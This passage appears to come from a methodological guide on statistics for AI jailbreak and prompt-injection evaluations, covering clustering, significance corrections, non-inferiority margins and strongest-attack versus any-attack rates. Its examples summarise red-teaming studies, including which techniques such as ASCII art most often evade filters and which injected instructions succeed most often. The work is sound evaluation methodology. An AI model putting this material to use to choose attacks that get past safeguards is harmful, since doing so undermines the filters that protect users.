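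The correction is an improvement, since a team that trusted the first p-value would have chosen A with confidence. But "no clear difference" is still a poor description of two systems whose strongest-attack success rates are 100% and 10%. When the items within each attack are averaged, the difference between the systems is +90 points for one attack and −10 points for each of the other 19. The +90 is the most important fact about A's security, but its main effect in the corrected test is to inflate the standard error.

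A large enough test set would make the difference significant again. Suppose the tester collects 400 attacks and 500 goals, and the proportions stay the same, so that one attack in 20 works on A (and achieves every goal) and one goal in ten is weak on B. The two-way standard error falls to 0.0173, z is −2.9 and the p-value is about 0.004. The test accounts for the clustering and correctly finds that A has the lower average, but the strongest-attack rates haven't changed.

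### Choosing the clusters

When groups are nested, the usual advice is to cluster at the highest level at which the groups are independent. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), on evaluating medical prediction models, gives the example of repeated measurements within visits within patients, where clustering by patient accounts for all the dependence below that level. In a set of attacks, paraphrases belong to templates and templates may belong to families, so the family is the natural cluster. Clustering by template would ignore the dependence between templates from the same family.

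Attacks and goals are crossed, meaning every attack is tried on every goal, so neither is nested in the other and there is no higher level to cluster by. Clustering by only one of them can be badly misleading. With 500 goals and the original 20 attacks, clustering by goal gives a z of −3.7, which looks decisive. But clustering by attack gives the same standard error as before, 0.0487, because adding goals provides no information about how other attacks would perform.

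The right clusters also depend on the claim. If a developer cares only about these 20 attacks, the choice of attacks adds no sampling error, because they aren't a sample from a larger set. Clustering by goal is then enough, and the z of −3.7 is valid evidence about the average over those 20. Qiu shows this principle on another maths benchmark. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when each draw took all the problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations of subject and difficulty, but 99% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulties stayed fixed.

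Security claims usually extend beyond the tested attacks, because attackers can use others. Clustering by attack suits such claims better, but it treats the tested attacks as a random sample of the attacks that could occur, which they rarely are.

### Clustering in BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues give an unusually complete example of these corrections applied to attack data. They study filters, so an attacker succeeds when a filter misses a jailbreak. They built a dataset from 620 harmful base prompts and 100 harmless ones. Each prompt went through nine "generation slots", eight for individual jailbreak techniques and one shared by five psychological techniques. After discarding 74 faulty translations, they had 6,406 prompts.

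The second dataset came from an existing tool called BET, which combines 148 building blocks into 843 attack configurations. Applying these to ten harmful requests and one harmless one produced 9,069 prompts, so the second dataset is larger than the first but has far fewer goals.

The median design effect was 1.8 on the first dataset and about 53 on BET. BET's over 8,000 harmful prompts therefore carry about as much information as 160 independent ones, while the roughly 5,500 in the first dataset carry about as much as 3,000. By the formula above, the correlation within a base prompt is slightly lower on BET (around 0.06) than on the first dataset (0.10). BET's design effect is larger almost entirely because its clusters are larger, with each request appearing in more than 800 prompts.

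To compare filters, they used a clustered version of McNemar's test, published by Durkalski and colleagues in 2003. With clusters of equal size, its statistic is

χ² = ( Σ_k (b_k − c_k) )² / Σ_k (b_k − c_k)²

where b_k and c_k count the items in cluster k on which only the first or only the second system fails. If every item is its own cluster, this reduces to the ordinary McNemar statistic. For A and B, it falls from 17.9 with independent items to exactly 1.0 with attacks as clusters, because (45 − 19 × 5)² and 45² + 19 × 5² are both 2,500.

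The researchers compared the five filters with the highest average detection on four jailbreak datasets, clustering by base prompt on the two datasets described here. All ten pairs differed significantly without clustering, and eight still did with it. The two exceptions were gpt-oss-120b's 1.3-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano's 0.9-point lead over gpt-oss-120b. With clustering, their p-values were 0.042 and 0.012, above the threshold of 0.005 used to allow for ten comparisons. The 1.4-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano remained clearly significant, presumably because it was more consistent across base prompts.

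So the correction mattered only for close comparisons. Lakera Guard ranked first among the filters with or without it, detecting 95.3% of attacks but also flagging 81.9% of harmless prompts.

BET has only ten requests to use as clusters, so its standard errors are probably somewhat too small. Correcting them is unlikely to restore significance to the two results that lost it or to overturn the other eight, whose p-values are all below one in ten million.

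Clustering by base prompt accounts for the choice of goals but not for the choice of techniques, which differed widely. The median detection rate for ASCII art prompts was only 11.6%, and 17 of the 19 filters missed more than half of them. Generalising to new techniques would have required clustering by technique as well, which would probably have made the intervals much wider. For a defender, though, a technique that gets past most filters most of the time is a more urgent finding than any of the differences between averages.

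### The tasks behind 949 pairs

In their comparison of automated and hand-written prompt injections, Chen and colleagues ran McNemar tests on 949 pairs of a user task (what the user asked for) and an injection task (what the attacker wants). The pairs come from the AgentDojo benchmark, which combines every user task with every injection task in the same domain: 40 × 14 for office work, 20 × 7 for travel, 21 × 5 for Slack and 16 × 9 for banking. The 949 pairs are therefore built from only 97 user tasks and 35 injection tasks.

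An earlier version of the benchmark had 629 pairs from the same 97 user tasks. The other 320 come from eight injection tasks for office work that were added later. These tasks first appeared in a modified copy of the benchmark, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and according to it, they all involve mass theft of data. They increased the number of pairs by half without adding any user tasks, and they are probably more alike than most injection tasks.

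The paper's appendix on significance uses the number of pairs as its sample size and mentions no adjustment for shared tasks. It describes the outcomes as following a Poisson-binomial distribution, in which pairs can have different probabilities of success but must still be independent.

The correction hardly matters for the main results. The gap between 58% and 23.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash is around 16 standard errors if the pairs are independent, and only a design effect of nearly 70 would make it nonsignificant. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much more fragile. It comes from the 144 banking pairs, where the automated method succeeded 12.6% of the time and the best template 5.7%, with a p-value of 0.031. A design effect of 1.21 would raise that p-value above 0.05. With nine pairs per user task, a correlation of 0.03 between the differences would produce a design effect that large.

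A reader who has only the published p-value can do this calculation by converting it to a z (here 2.16), dividing by 1.96 and squaring the result. If the answer is close to 1, the finding depends on the items being almost completely independent.

### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors are estimates, and they tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Qiu measured this problem for the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole clusters to see how much the average varies. With 100 maths problems, its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time when the problems came from 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, they contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because resampling a single cluster can't reveal any variation between clusters.

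Rare but powerful attacks make this worse. Suppose one in 20 of all possible attacks achieves every goal against A, the rest achieve none, and a tester draws 20 attacks at random. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the sample contains none of the powerful attacks. In that case A's ASR is 0%, B's is 10%, and the difference is −10 points for every attack. The standard error clustered by attack is then zero, even though the test missed every attack that works on A.

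Corrections for small numbers of clusters rely on the same clusters and can't supply information about attacks that nobody tried. Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark. Widening the ordinary intervals using this estimate brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated maths sets, but coverage was only 76% for ten templates when the model had 16 attempts at each problem. A tester with five attack templates might similarly use a correlation from tests of older systems, though this would be risky if the new system had a very different defence.

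### Intervals for small samples

Even with independent items, the simple 95% interval is unreliable in small samples, including when the success rate is far from 0% or 100%. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals performed well.

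The Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior and S successes in N independent items, the updated distribution for the ASR is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). To compare two systems tested on separate items, a tester can draw many values from each system's distribution and look at the differences. In the earlier example, where 4 of 20 attacks succeeded against one system and 8 of 20 against another, the probability that the second system is easier to break is roughly 91%. This is more useful than "not significant", although it depends on the prior.

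Clustering makes a small sample effectively even smaller. Earlier, no successes in 100 items gave a Wilson interval from 0% to 3.7%. If those items were ten templates applied to ten goals each, and each template worked on either all of its goals or none, the result would amount to no successes in ten trials, and the interval would run from 0% to 28%.

The clustered standard error doesn't solve the problem, because it too relies on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that intervals based on it were still too narrow in small samples. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. The test favoured this model because they generated the data from the same model and priors, but in further simulations with mismatched priors it generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

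There is no agreed minimum number of items. The software package evalstats, introduced in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15. For clustered data, it seems sensible to apply such limits to the number of clusters. The BET dataset would then fall short, since it has thousands of prompts but only ten harmful requests.

### Hierarchical models

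A hierarchical model describes the clusters directly instead of correcting the standard error afterwards. For attack a applied to goal g against system s, one version is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ_s + u_as + v_gs

where p is the probability of success, μ_s is the system's general level of vulnerability, u_as is how much better or worse than usual the attack does against that system, and v_gs does the same for the goal. The model treats the attack effects as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its spread from the data. It does the same for the goal effects. Crossed attacks and goals then need no special treatment.

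NIST compared models of this kind with simpler methods on real and simulated benchmarks. When the models' assumptions fitted the data, both gave similar estimates of accuracy, but the models estimated uncertainty more efficiently. The models also needed more assumptions, some of which a tester can check. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the UK AI Security Institute has released for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations.

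*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* adds its own models to that package and compares them with the cluster bootstrap. On a benchmark of AI agents, the bootstrap's estimates changed substantially with sample size, while the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to sample size. Methods that ignored the clusters gave biased estimates, which could lead researchers to report differences between models that aren't real.

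The version above assumes that attack and goal effects add together, that items are independent once those effects are known, and that the attacks in the test resemble those outside it. It also assumes a bell-shaped distribution of attack effects, which would describe system A badly, since one attack always works against it and 19 never do. With results this extreme, the data hardly limit the size of the effects, so the answer would depend heavily on the prior. Leaving out the system-specific part of the attack effect would be worse, because the model would then assume that an attack unusually strong against A is also unusually strong against B.

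Hierarchical models also pull extreme results towards the average, especially results based on little data. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) presents this as an advantage because it dampens the noise from tasks with few questions, and it usually is one when averaging over many tasks. But suppose data from other attacks lead a model to centre success rates on 5%, with as much weight as results on 20 goals. A new attack that succeeds on all three goals it is tested on would then have an estimated success rate of (1 + 3)/(20 + 3), or 17%. Three successes could be luck, so some caution is reasonable, but a tester looking for the strongest attack should try that one on more goals before accepting the 17% estimate.

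## Comparing systems across many harm categories

Safety benchmarks often sort their goals into harm categories, such as fraud, malware and hate speech, and report an attack success rate for each. This can reveal a weakness that the overall average hides. But it replaces one comparison between two systems with 20 or more, and the usual 5% significance threshold is meant for a single test.

The same statistics apply whether a category is a kind of harm, a language or a type of attack. In the running example, each of the 20 attacks can serve as a category of 50 items.

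### Why 20 tests produce false alarms

Suppose two systems are equally secure in every category, and a tester compares them in each of 20 categories at the 5% level. Each test then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

and on average one category will show a significant difference that isn't real. If the tester reports only that category and doesn't mention the other 19 tests, readers can't tell that the result is probably luck.

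Drug trials have the same problem because they usually measure several outcomes, called endpoints. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that false conclusions become more likely as a trial analyses more endpoints, unless the analysis adjusts for how many there are.

### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05 and 20 categories, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0025. The same rule gave the threshold of 0.005 for BELLS-O's ten comparisons.

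Holm's method starts at the same threshold but relaxes it along the way:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until the largest faces 0.05.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Everything before it is significant, and everything from there on is not.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both keep the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests, at 5% or less, however the tests are related. Holm detects every difference that Bonferroni detects and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that it is simpler to explain.

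The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even if some of them exceeded their own thresholds.

This controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences a tester reports. If a tester reports 40 differences, a couple may well be false. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

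Here are the thresholds for five invented p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni correction gives one significant difference, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a team that wants a list of categories to investigate and can accept a few false leads. Holm is safer for a public claim that a system is worse on malware.

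### The running example, category by category

One simple way to combine categories is to count how many each system wins. A has the lower success rate in 19 of the 20 categories and B in one. A sign test calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each system were equally likely to win each category:

p = 2 × (1 + 20)/2²⁰ = 0.00004

System A beats system B by 10 points in each of 19 harm categories and loses the remaining one by 90. A sign test would show strong evidence for A because it ignores the size of each win and loss. It also treats the 19 wins as independent, although the same five weak goals in B produced all of them.

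A sign-flip test does account for the size of each category's difference. It tries every combination of plus and minus signs on the differences and counts how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a one-sided version across harm categories to compare ways of forecasting a model's failures. For A and B, the two-sided p-value is 0.50, because the average depends mostly on the sign of the 90-point difference. A test that only counts wins gives p = 0.00004 on the same 20 differences.

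Separate McNemar tests are more informative. In the category that is fatal to A, 45 items break only A and none break only B, so the exact p-value is 2 × 0.5⁴⁵, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. In each of the other 19 categories, none break only A and five break only B, so the p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625. Only the fatal category is significant after Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. If six items broke only B in each of the other categories instead of five, those 19 p-values would each be 0.031. The fatal category would still be the only significant one under Bonferroni and Holm, but all 20 would be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg.

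The test on the overall average missed A's weakness, but the category tests detect it easily because the category has 50 goals.

### When a category is too small

Suppose the tester had only five goals per category. If the fatal attack achieved all five on A and none on B, the p-value would be 0.0625, so even a total failure in that category would not be significant, with or without a correction for multiple comparisons. The same pattern would need at least six goals to bring the p-value below 0.05.

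Correcting for multiple tests raises this minimum. With 20 tests, nine breaks that all fall on one system give p = 0.0039, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, so a tester needs ten. If A failed on nine of 50 goals in some category and B failed on none, the 18-point difference would not count as significant. Corrections reduce false alarms but make it harder to report a real weakness in a category with few samples. For security, missing a real weakness can be the more harmful mistake.

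*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of the five-item problem. It tests whether AI agents carry out authorised requests and refuse unauthorised ones, with and without extra information about who is asking and what that person may do. In one comparison of 45 requests, the extra information made Qwen 3.6 Plus fail five authorised requests that it had previously completed, and it completed none that it had previously failed. The success rate fell by 11 percentage points, but p was 0.0625. The paper marks such comparisons as unable to reach significance, which is good practice because a reader might otherwise mistake them for evidence of no change.

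Too few repeated runs cause the same problem. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) measured attack success rates on four generations of Google's Gemma models, with three runs for each. The rates were between 33% and 35% on Gemma 3 and between 10% and 31% on Gemma 2. These ranges don't overlap, yet a two-sided permutation test comparing three runs with three can't produce a p-value below 0.10.

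Before running any attacks, a tester can calculate the smallest p-value each category could produce, and should probably merge or enlarge categories that can't reach the significance threshold. If the data have already been collected, the tester can still report that attacks succeeded on all five goals. A reproducible success proves that the attack is possible, whatever the p-value of the comparison with another system.

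### The claim decides the correction

Not every claim about several categories needs a correction. Consider two claims about A:

- A is worse than B in at least one category.
- A is no worse than B in any category.

The claim that A is worse in at least one category needs a correction for multiple testing, because any of the 20 tests could find a difference by chance. In the example, the difference is still clearly significant after correction, since multiplying the p-value by 20 gives about 10⁻¹².

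System A can be called no worse in any category only if it passes a test in every one, but each test can use the ordinary 5% level. If A is in fact unacceptably worse on fraud, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the fraud test, and having to pass 19 other tests as well can't increase its chance of being wrongly cleared. This is an intersection-union test, a method associated with the statistician Roger Berger. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014), he contrasts it with union-intersection tests, in which each individual test has to be stricter to keep the overall error rate at the intended level. The FDA makes a similar distinction between trials that must show an effect on every main endpoint and trials that need only one.

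Adding a multiple-comparisons correction to an intersection-union test doesn't make it less safe, but it wastes data. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an updated model that was slightly worse than allowed in one of 32 categories. The uncorrected test approved it 2.6% of the time, already below the 5% target. Dividing the significance level by 32 cut this to 0.05%, but also caused the test to reject more good updates.

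Testers need a correction if they try several versions of a system on the same data and release any that passes. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidate models that were all slightly worse than the rules allowed. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. A Bonferroni correction over the 100 candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The correction depends on the number of candidates, so adding categories doesn't change it.

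### Non-inferiority tests and margins

No finite test can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so "no worse" needs a precise meaning. A non-inferiority test defines it with a margin, the largest increase in attack success rate that the tester will accept. The null hypothesis is that A's rate exceeds B's by at least the margin. The tester rejects it, and accepts A as no worse, only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the increase is below the margin.

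A may still be worse even if ordinary tests find no significant difference in any category, because small samples give noisier data that make a real difference harder to detect. Treating that result as proof that A is no worse would make approval easier with smaller samples. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model is really 20 points worse, the margin is five points and the standard error is ten. A rule that approves the model unless the data show significant harm would approve it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a non-inferiority test.

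Correcting for many categories makes the first rule even weaker, because stricter thresholds detect fewer harms. In the simulation with the slightly bad update, this rule approved the update 92.7% of the time with one category and 99.7% with 32. Approving it would not have been a disaster, since it exceeded the allowed loss by only a tenth, but the rise in approvals is more worrying than the exact figure. The correction makes it easier for a report to find no significant difference in any category, even though "after Bonferroni correction" may sound rigorous.

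*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) illustrates the difference between these two standards. It tested whether adding curated material to a model's prompt would worsen answers to unrelated questions, scored from 0 to 5, with a margin of 0.25. For one model, scores on general questions changed by +0.05, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.13, which lies within the margin. Across five models, scores on the worst-case group of questions changed by −0.23, with an interval from −0.63 to +0.05. This interval includes zero, so the drop isn't significant, but it also includes losses more than twice the margin. The paper therefore reports that it detected no regression there, but doesn't claim to have ruled one out.

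The tester has to set the margin from the threat model before seeing the results. Different categories can have different margins, since a one-point increase might be tolerable for rude language but not for help with weapons. In the running example, B would pass as no worse than A in any category with a margin of 20 points, because the upper bound on its extra failures is 19.9 points in each of the 19 categories where it does worse. A would fail because of the 90-point gap in the remaining category. Unlike the test on the mean and the sign test, this analysis favours B. But 20 points is a generous margin, and neither system would pass with a margin of ten.

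Tighter margins need a lot of data. Suppose two systems are equally secure but get different results on 10% of items, with each doing better on half of those. In a single category, it takes about 250 items to have an 80% chance of showing that one system is no more than five percentage points worse than the other. To have the same chance of passing in all 20 categories, each category needs about 620 items, if the categories are independent. The threshold for each test is the same, but with 20 tests there are more chances to fail one by bad luck.

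Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and allowed a loss of three percentage points on each digit. Every updated version failed the test, even though the updates were 95% to 96% accurate on average, compared with 94.8% for the existing network. A sharper test would have needed less data, because theirs used a cautious bound that works for any scores between fixed limits. Even so, a few dozen items per category will rarely be enough to establish that an update is safe in every category.

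### What a category with no successes shows

Sometimes the question is how secure a single system is in each category. The most common encouraging result is a category in which every attack failed. An upper confidence bound then shows how high the true attack success rate could still plausibly be.

The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies to the share of attacks that a filter misses. With k successes in n independent items and an error level β, it is

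upper bound = the (1 − β) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

For k = 0 this simplifies to 1 − β^(1/n). At the usual 5% level (β = 0.05), it is close to 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

A tester who wants all 20 bounds to be correct at once can use the Bonferroni correction, which replaces β = 0.05 with 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance that any of the bounds is too low is then at most 5%.

| Successes | Bound for one category | Bound for each of 20 jointly |
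|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45.1% | 69.8% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 5 of 50 | 19.9% | 27.4% |
| 0 of 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

In the running example, each of A's 19 perfect categories has an upper bound of 5.8% when considered alone, and 11.3% when the bounds must hold for all categories at once. A tester needs the joint bound to claim that no category has a success rate above some figure. Lowering the joint bound to 1% would require 597 items with no successes in each category, or almost 12,000 items in all, compared with 299 for a single category considered alone.

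Overall totals can hide how little evidence a benchmark provides about its smaller categories. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that if none of them succeeded, the bound on the overall rate would be 0.57%. But when *Safety Paradox* (2026) used a language model to sort the prompts into seven categories, 296 fell under illegal activity and only eight under privacy violations. With no successes, the bound would be 1.0% for illegal activity and 31% for privacy. Making the bounds hold jointly for all seven categories would raise them to 1.7% and 46%.

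Other benchmarks have even smaller categories. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) breaks down results on HarmBench, another common benchmark, and notes that many subcategories contain only one to five harmful behaviours. It sensibly limits its list of the most vulnerable subcategories to those with at least five. When a subcategory has one behaviour and the attack fails, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 95%, so the result is almost uninformative.

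For rare harms, even a large sample with no observed harm may not help much in telling two rates apart. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a halving that a safety report might claim. A run of 520 prompts with no harm is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. All these figures also assume that the items are independent.

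### What recent studies do

Siu and colleagues ran 270 McNemar tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. They compared each of ten models with and without three kinds of extra information, in three families of attack, and ran three tests for each of the 90 combinations. These tests compare conditions for the same model, not different models, but running many of them still makes false positives more likely.

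The paper explains this choice and checks whether it mattered. Of the 90 main tests, 63 were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce at most four or five. After a Bonferroni correction for all 90 tests, 51 remained significant. The main conclusions rest on patterns across many models, so losing 12 individual results doesn't affect them. A reader interested in one model and attack family should still use the corrected threshold, which requires at least 12 changes out of 45, even if all are in the same direction.

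Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, applied Holm's correction to 37 tests. Four models each made 100 attempts to break into a deliberately vulnerable server. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the files on one service in 61% of runs and a small Qwen model in 79%. The raw p-value of 0.009 became 0.052 after correction, so Erdem treats the difference as not significant. Holm's method multiplied this p-value by about six because most of the other tests had smaller p-values. A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied it by 37, giving roughly 0.3.

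Other caveats may matter more for that result than the correction. Overloaded servers cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and Claude ran with a different randomness setting from the other models, so even a tiny corrected p-value wouldn't have shown which model was the better attacker. Erdem does make clear that the correction covers all the tests in the two comparison tables, chosen without regard to which came out significant. Without such a statement, an author could shrink the correction by leaving out tests with nonsignificant results.

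Correcting for multiple comparisons sometimes changes nothing. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) used Holm's method on seven tests of what makes an attack work, and all five significant results remained significant. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) compares safety scores between harm domains using Tukey's method, which is designed for comparing every pair of group averages. The score for child and animal abuse differed from the score for malicious use by 0.168 (adjusted p = 0.035) and from the score for hate speech by 0.161 (adjusted p = 0.052). Only the first gap is significant at the 0.05 level, though the two are nearly equal, which shows how arbitrary the cut-off can be.

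Some of the most useful category results need no test at all. Behind the Claude model's 10.7% average in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* were these rates for each type of injected instruction:

| What the injection tried to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Override the original instructions | 0% |
| Break the required output format | 1% |
| Leak information | 2% |
| Suppress information | 5% |
| Falsify information | 45% |

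If the trials were evenly divided, each rate comes from about 120 of them. No reasonable correction would make 45% look like 5%.

### Why the worst category looks worse than it is

After comparing categories, a tester will naturally report the one with the highest attack success rate. That rate is usually an overestimate. A category can rank worst because of real weakness, chance in the sample, or both, and picking the maximum tends to select categories whose measured rates are too high by chance.

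Suppose a system has a true attack success rate of 10% in all 20 categories. The highest observed category rate will average about 30% with 10 items per category, 18.5% with 50, and 12.5% with 500. A system tested on many small categories will therefore tend to look worse than the same system tested on a few large ones.

This can reverse a comparison. Imagine another system with a true rate of 15% in one category and zero in the other 19. With 50 items per category, its observed worst rate will average 15%, because no other category can overtake it. The system with 10% everywhere will usually look worse, at 18.5%, although its true worst rate is lower. (The same bias affects the choice of the strongest attack.)

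*Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of jailbreak defences, tests five defences on each of six models against no defence, and doesn't correct for making 30 comparisons. The largest increase in attack success was on the model Phi-4, where the defence SmoothLLM raised the rate from 24% to 38%. With 100 prompts in each condition, a two-proportion test gives p = 0.03, but a Bonferroni correction for 30 comparisons raises it to 0.97. SmoothLLM may well make Phi-4 less safe, and *Breaking the Assumptions* offers a plausible mechanism. But the 14-point increase is the largest of 30 estimates, so the true increase is probably smaller.

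The best remedy is to find the worst category with one set of data and measure it with another. A tester can pick the category from half of the items and estimate its rate from the other half, or collect fresh items for it. The second estimate is free of selection bias, but it will miss the true worst rate if the first sample pointed to the wrong category. Without fresh data, a tester can still use joint confidence bounds, which account for the number of categories. In the category where all 50 attacks on A succeeded, the joint lower bound is 89%, so chance variation among 20 categories can't explain the result.

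## Reporting the strongest attack in a set

An attacker who can choose among attacks won't succeed at the average rate. A tester can calculate two better figures from the same results. The strongest-attack rate is the highest ASR that any single attack reaches over all the goals. The any-attack rate is the share of goals on which at least one attack in the set succeeds.

### How the two rates are related

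Let s(a, g) be 1 if attack a achieves goal g and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose there are G goals. Then

strongest-attack rate = max over a of [ (1/G) Σ_g s(a, g) ]

any-attack rate = (1/G) Σ_g [ max over a of s(a, g) ]

Some papers report robustness instead of ASR. Robustness is the share of goals on which an attack fails, or one minus the attack's ASR, so the attack with the highest ASR has the lowest robustness. A minimum robustness of 30% over a set of attacks is therefore the same result as a maximum ASR of 70%.

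The strongest-attack rate cannot exceed the any-attack rate. If a is the strongest attack, then on each goal g, s(a, g) is at most the maximum over all attacks, because a is one of them. Averaging over the goals shows that a's ASR is at most the any-attack rate. The two rates are equal only if the strongest attack achieves every goal that any attack achieves, as is the case for both A and B in the running example.

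The any-attack rate can be much higher than the strongest-attack rate when attacks succeed on different goals. Suppose one attack achieves the first 25 of 50 goals and another achieves the other 25. The strongest-attack rate is 50%, but the two attacks together achieve all 50 goals, so the any-attack rate is 100%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives a two-image version of this example and extends it to n attacks that each break a different one of n images. With 50 attacks and 50 images, the strongest-attack rate would be 2% and the any-attack rate would still be 100%.

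The strongest-attack rate suits an attacker with one reusable method, such as someone who finds a template online and applies it to everything. The any-attack rate assumes the attacker picks a different attack for each goal, which usually requires seeing which attacks work or having a copy of the system to practise on. Goodfellow points out that some attackers can't do this. A system with random outputs may not fail the same way twice, an attacker may run out of time, and a service may ban accounts that try one attack after another, although bans don't stop someone who practises on their own copy.

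The any-attack rate also makes significance testing straightforward, because each goal has a single yes/no outcome. In the running example, at least one attack succeeds on A but none on B for 45 goals, and the reverse never happens. An exact McNemar test therefore favours B with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, whereas McNemar's test on the 1,000 items favoured A.

### From image classifiers to jailbreaks

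This way of reporting comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers in that field often listed a model's error rate under many attacks and treated good results against most of them as a sign of strength. Goodfellow objected that an attacker would use the most effective attack, "not a random attack drawn from a long list", and proposed taking the worst result for each image before averaging. The checklist *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, gave the same advice a few months later. It noted that this also helps when one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y, since each defence gets a single score.

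In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) turned the advice into a standard tool called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. They applied it to 49 published models with non-random defences. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. One model classified 89% of images correctly under one of the four attacks and none under two of the others.

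In those results, the choice between the two rates hardly matters. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points more than the best single attack on the same model. Carlini and co-authors had also observed that the two rates are often very close in practice, though they still preferred the per-example figure. The gap can be much bigger for language models.

### Variants of the same attack

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, from May 2026, measured this gap for two families of jailbreak on 100 goals from HarmBench. The first, PAIR, uses one language model to revise prompts aimed at another. The researchers combined its three published templates with one, two or three rounds of revision, for nine variants. The second, bijection learning, hides requests in a code, and they tested 36 combinations of its settings. They scored the results with HarmBench's own classifier.

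| Attack family and target | Variants | Mean ASR | Best variant | Any variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The any-attack rate is 18 to 33 points above the best variant's rate in every row. The Llama result is perhaps the most worrying, because a developer might accept 17% without realising that other settings of the same attack raise the total to 43%. The choice of attack family also matters, since Qwen looks weaker than Mistral under PAIR but stronger under bijection learning.

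The paper attributes the gap to different variants breaking different goals, but extra tries may also explain much of it. With one round of revision, the three PAIR templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of goals against Mistral. If their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 = 49% of goals, close to the measured 48%. The same pattern could appear if success depended heavily on luck, in which case three runs of the best template might do about as well as one run of each. The study didn't include that comparison. The distinction makes little difference to an attacker, but it would help a developer decide which templates to block.

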